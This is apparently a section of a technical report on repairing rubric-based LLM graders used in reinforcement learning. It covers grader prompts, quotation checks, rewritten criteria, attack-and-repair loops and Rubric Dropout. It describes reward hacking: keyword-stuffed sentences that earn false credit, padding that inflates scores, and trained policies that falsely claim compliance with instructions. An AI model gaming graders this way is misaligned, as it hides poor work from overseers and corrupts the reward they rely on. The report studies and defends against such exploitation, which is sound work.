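Correcting a score for length leaves the wrong verdicts in place. To fix the verdicts, developers can change the grader's instructions, the criteria, or how training uses them. Hardly anyone has tried these repairs on deliberately padded or stuffed answers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Telling the grader to ignore length

The easiest repair is to add a few lines to the grader's prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instructs the grader not to reward length or the number of examples, and not to penalize a brief answer that fully meets a criterion. Extra content counts only if it is correct, relevant and new. For criteria about coverage, the grader has to distinguish a superficial mention from real treatment.

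They report no run without these lines, so the lines' effect is unknown. Training raised the system's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 57.0% to 68.1%, but the untrained model had the same prompt, so this gain doesn't show whether the lines helped.

The scoring rule gives some protection that doesn't depend on the grader obeying instructions. The rubric has hard rules, which the grader marks 0 or 1, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and its principle scores average $\bar{p}$, its total is

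$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so an answer can't make up for a missed hard rule by looking thorough. Padding can still break a tie, and 41–42% of the answer pairs in their benchmarks tied on the hard rules. Keyword stuffing could even raise scores more under this formula, because false credit on one hard rule adds more to the score than all the principles can.

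Liu and Wang's grader can also run short Python programs. In one example, a user asks for a reply that uses the letter p at least 15 times. One reply uses it 16 times and the other 13. The grader counted correctly, while a judge that only read the replies preferred the one with 13. A program could check a brevity criterion in the same way if the criterion sets a limit in words or characters.

Liu and Wang also trained policies against different graders. After training with a pairwise judge that had no tools, one policy ended 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test by claiming compliance, up from 1 before training. On another test, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. Policies trained with the tool-using grader made at most 2 claims of compliance on the first test. But a policy trained with another tool-free judge made only 1, so the lack of tools can't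 fully explain these claims.

### Asking for a quotation

A stronger method requires the grader to show where the answer meets a criterion. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RULERS that does this. It turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and copies out supporting passages. Each quotation must match the cited sentence word for word, which a program can check. The last step uses 200 graded examples to adjust the results to human scores.

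With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, removing the evidence step lowered agreement with human scores on all four datasets, though none of the drops is clearly larger than its sampling error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the drop was 0.05 for descriptions generated from data and between 0.02 and 0.025 for summaries and two sets of essays. The full system used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for asking directly for a score.

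These tests used ordinary texts, so they don't show whether the quotations help against padding or keyword stuffing. Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent evaluator may be easier to game once people learn its scoring patterns.

Requiring a grader to quote the answer can prevent it from awarding points for claims the answer doesn't make, as the warfarin example shows. The original answer says that vitamin K counteracts warfarin and that intake should stay steady. A generous grader might infer that the writer knows about clots and award those 3 points. If it has to quote the answer, it will find no sentence about clots. It could still quote the advice about steady intake, but anyone reading the quotation would see that it doesn't support the verdict.

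The stuffed copy contains a sentence with the right words: "Key topics here are sudden rises, drug strength, clots, the clinician and changes of diet." The grader can quote it exactly, and the program will find it in the answer. The program checks only that the sentence exists, not that it makes a claim, as the criterion requires. A sentence that only restates the criterion passes for the same reason.

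An evaluator could close this gap by calling the grader a second time, showing it only the quotation and the criterion, and asking whether the quotation states what the criterion requires. The list of topics should fail because it makes no claim about clots. The regrading in *OPD Before RL* went partway by rejecting quotations that were only headings or requests for an answer. But some quotations, such as "this raises the risk", lose their meaning out of context, so the second call would need the surrounding sentences too.

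No passage can prove that an answer contains no error, so for absence-based criteria the grader can instead quote the offending passage before it deducts points. This should reduce unfounded penalties, but it won't help the grader notice errors it has overlooked.

### Rewriting the criteria

If a criterion requires only a mention, the stuffed sentence meets it and should get the points, so changing the grader won't help. The criterion should instead require a claim that can be wrong. The table applies this to the clot criterion. The first version is deliberately loose, the second is from the original rubric, and the third splits the second in two. The last two columns give the points a correct grader would award.

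| Version | Criterion | Stuffed sentence | "A sudden rise in vitamin K weakens warfarin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Mentions drug strength and clots (3 points) | 3 | 0 |
| Claim | Explains that a sudden rise in vitamin K weakens the drug and raises the risk of clots (3 points) | 0 | 0 |
| Split claims | States that a sudden rise weakens the drug (2 points); states that it raises the risk of clots (1 point) | 0 | 2 |

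A rubric author can check a criterion by writing a false sentence that uses its vocabulary, such as "a sudden rise in vitamin K makes the drug stronger and clots less likely." This sentence would earn 3 points under the loose version of the criterion and none under the other two.

Splitting the criterion addresses the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, in which the grader gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. With separate items, an answer that says only that the drug gets weaker earns 2 points, and the grader no longer has to judge both parts in one verdict. The rubric's author should divide the original 3 points between the items, because giving each item the full 3 would reward extra sentences more than before.

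No study discussed here has measured how much such rewriting reduces false credit. Some measures of rubric quality could discourage it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, researchers deliberately damaged 60 expert rubrics, and one kind of damage merged separate criteria. The merged rubrics scored higher on a measure of their criteria's relevance to the task, because each remaining criterion covered more of it.

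The warfarin rubric also needs criteria that penalize padding. The author could split the earlier example, "is overly verbose" at −2, into two criteria that are easier to judge: "contains a sentence that does not help answer the question" and "repeats a point already made", each at −1. The original answer still scores 11/16, while the padded, repeated and stuffed copies should each score 10/16, or 0.63. If the author prefers a word limit, a program can check it.

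The new criteria have the unwanted side effect of raising an empty answer's score from 4/14 (0.29) to 6/16 (0.38), because an empty answer contains no error, no irrelevant sentence and no repetition.

### The disagreement over negative criteria

That side effect is central to a disagreement about how to write rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, which suggests adding criteria that answers can violate. *Rubricon*, a pipeline that generates rubrics automatically, gives its criteria only positive weights and removes any criterion that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. "Contains no medical error" is an obvious candidate for removal, since a reply that only says "ask your doctor" satisfies it.

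Rubricon evaluates its rubrics by how closely their ranking of eight models' answers matches the ranking under expert rubrics. Pruning raised the average correlation from 0.395 to 0.408 while cutting the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7. An earlier step raised the correlation more, from 0.362 to 0.388. In that step, a model wrote deliberately bad answers, a reviewer listed their defects, and the pipeline added criteria for the defects that the rubric had missed. These results support writing criteria against specific flaws, though the pruning rule may later discard some of them.

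A second pruning rule could remove useful criteria about brevity. Rubricon drops a criterion if a weaker model's answers meet it more often than a stronger model's, with a cutoff of 10 percentage points. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, they will fail "does not repeat itself" more often, and the rule could treat the criterion as misaligned even though the repetition is a real fault.

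Neither side's evidence settles the question. Mahmoud and colleagues report correlations from training but did no run with more negative criteria. Rubricon is evaluated mainly on agreement with expert rubrics, which, at least on HealthBench, also put most of their weight on whether content is present. A policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.03 higher on HealthBench than one trained with a rival method's, but HealthBench scores can rise while answers become bloated.

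The free points inflate a benchmark average, but they don't train a policy to give empty answers, which resolves part of the disagreement. Under HealthBench's rule, negative criteria can only subtract, so an empty answer scores 0. For answers to the same prompt, Mahmoud and colleagues' formula only multiplies that score by a constant and shifts it, so both rules rank the answers the same way unless clipping at zero changes a score. GRPO compares answers within a prompt and standardizes their scores, so without clipping it would make the same update under either rule.

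Evasion scores better than a real attempt if the penalties the attempt risks outweigh the points it can earn. Under the revised warfarin rubric, an answer that states the counteraction but is wordy and repetitive scores 9/16, above the empty answer's 6/16. If it also contains a medical error, it scores 5/16, below the empty answer. That ranking may be right for a dangerous error but would be wrong for wordiness alone, so the style penalties should total less than the points for the smallest useful answer.

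Rubricon checks whether an evasive answer passes a single criterion. A rubric author would learn more by testing a negative criterion on two copies of the same answer that differ only in the flaw. The author would keep the criterion if the two copies get different scores, then grade an evasive answer against the whole rubric to check that it scores near the bottom. A training experiment could compare rubrics built this way with Rubricon's pruned ones, tracking answer length and the preferences of people who don't see the rubric.

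### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric by writing answers that exploit it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a loop of attack and repair. A model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion and still do the task badly. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that the revision keeps the valid criteria.

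In one example, a rubric's only criterion is that the answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a criterion for the city's location.

The researchers measured how often the resulting rubrics scored the better of two answers higher, averaged over nine sets of answer pairs.

| Rubrics | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 70.1% |
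| Attack loop, but without writing out the answers | 71.7% |
| Answers written out, but not as attacks | 72.8% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results are encouraging, but preference accuracy is an imperfect measure of a rubric. Liu and Wang trained a rubric generator to raise that accuracy, which rose by 1.0 point on average, but its rubrics became less like those of experts. On chat questions, the share of its criteria that matched an expert's fell from 37.5% to 29.3%. Words like "practical" and "engaging" became more common in its rubrics, and a grader can easily confuse such vague qualities with length.

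RubricArmor would also miss many of the probes in this report. It looks only for bad answers that get full marks, whereas padding might raise an answer's score only from 0.64 to 0.86. A developer could adapt the loop by counting any undeserved rise in score as a successful attack. But rewriting the rubric may not help when the grader has misread a sound criterion.

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests generated rubrics without repairing them. Each of its 169 tasks requires a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. In one task, the user wants a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%". An attacking model wrote that and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

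That example shows the risk of rewriting a criterion to require a claim instead of a mention. The rubric's author had made the criterion specific and easy to check, but the claim in it was unsupported. A false claim in a criterion can do more harm than a vague one, because even a perfect grader will enforce it.

On 150 of the tasks, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. On these harder tasks, attackers exploited a crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers 64% of the time, and rubrics from seven of the models were exploited more often than that. Rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on the 45 tasks. Adding safety guidance to the prompt for writing rubrics did not make the other rubrics as resistant.

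The absolute rates are uncertain and mean little by themselves because they depend on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, changing only that check raised the rate from 33.3% to 75.6% in one configuration and to 66.7% in another. A developer can still compare two rubric generators under the same check.

### Hiding criteria during training

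Even a repaired rubric stays the same throughout training, which gives the policy time to find whatever weaknesses remain. Yang and colleagues, the Scale AI team mentioned earlier for its runs with Qwen3 policies, try to prevent this by hiding part of the rubric at each step. They call the method Rubric Dropout. With $m_k$ equal to 1 if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if it is hidden, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

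where $w_k$ is the weight and $s_k$ is the grader's verdict. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same selection, because otherwise some would score higher just by drawing easier criteria. At least three criteria always remain. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no grading cost.

The team measured exploitation by the proxy-gold gap, which is the difference between the training grader's score (the proxy, from GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge's score (the gold, from Claude Sonnet 4.6) on the same answers. A constant gap could mean only that one judge gives higher scores, so exploitation is indicated by a gap that widens while the gold score falls. Without dropout, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions grew from 29 to 44 points.

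The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in points out of 100. Each cell shows three results, first without dropout, then with about 30% of the criteria hidden, then with about 50% hidden.

| Policy and field | Gold score | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.3 / 38.7 / 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.2 / 29.9 / 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 43.2 / 44.4 |
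| 4B, science | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.6 / 40.1 / 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 50.7 / 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 45.2 / 43.9 |

Dropout helped most in science. For the smallest policy in medicine, the gold score hardly changed and the gap grew slightly. Most of the gap remained in every row.

Dropout slows the decline in gold score but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest policy's gold score peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better, since its score of 67.5 was about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. But finding the peak in time requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which in this case cost 20 times as much per token.

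Dropout can't remove false credit, because the grader's verdicts don't change. Suppose a stock phrase earns false credit on one of ten equally weighted criteria, which adds 0.1 to the score. If half of the criteria are hidden, the phrase adds 0.2 when its criterion is kept and nothing when it is hidden, so it still adds 0.1 on average, but less steadily. The researchers suggest, as an intuition, that this variation makes narrow tricks harder to learn. A general claim of compliance that fools the grader on every criterion would earn its reward whichever criteria were hidden.

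Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and hides them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It improved the gold score further at the same dropout rate.

### Retesting after a repair

A repair needs a test on prompts its designer hasn't used. If the designer saw the stuffed warfarin answer and told the grader to ignore sentences beginning "Key topics here are", the grader would pass that probe but fail when the keywords were introduced with different wording. The retest should therefore apply the same kinds of edits, in the same doses but with new text, to held-out prompts, and grade every version with both the old and new graders.

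The retest also has to show that good answers keep their scores. A grader made stricter about length may mark down an answer that needs to be long. One that requires quotations may reject a claim made across two sentences. Peng and colleagues saw this kind of overcorrection when a stricter prompt made their most accurate grader worse on ordinary coding logs.

The tester should include both long answers that people have judged complete and free of padding and brief answers that meet every criterion. For the warfarin question, the brief one could be: "Vitamin K counteracts warfarin. A sudden rise weakens the drug and raises your risk of clots, so tell your clinician before a big change of diet." These 26 words earn full marks under both the original rubric and the revised one. If the repaired grader gives them less, the repair has added a requirement that isn't in the rubric.

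The invented test with 200 prompts shows how a repair can overcorrect, reducing false credit but increasing total errors. The answers had 600 unmet criteria and 1,400 met ones. Suppose the repair reduces false credit on stuffed answers from 90 verdicts to 30 but increases the number of met criteria the grader misses from 28 to 112. Total errors rise from 118 to 142, but a tester who looked only at false credit would report that the repair had removed two-thirds of the problem. Testers should therefore report the share of met criteria the grader misses alongside the false-credit rate, separately for long and brief answers.

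Repairs to a rubric need similar controls. RubricArmor regrades the bad answer before accepting a revision, but not a good one, so it could accept a revision that adds a requirement many good answers fail. ImpossibleRubrics includes 48 tasks that do have an answer, 36 of which resemble the impossible ones. These can be used to check whether a cautious rubric rewards refusal too freely. A model's review of the rubric is a poor substitute for such tests. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to name the fault in each rubric or answer "none", recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

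Every repair also changes what a score means. A model that scored 0.62 under the old grader and 0.58 under the new one may not have become worse, so the developer has to regrade the earlier answers with the new one before comparing the scores.
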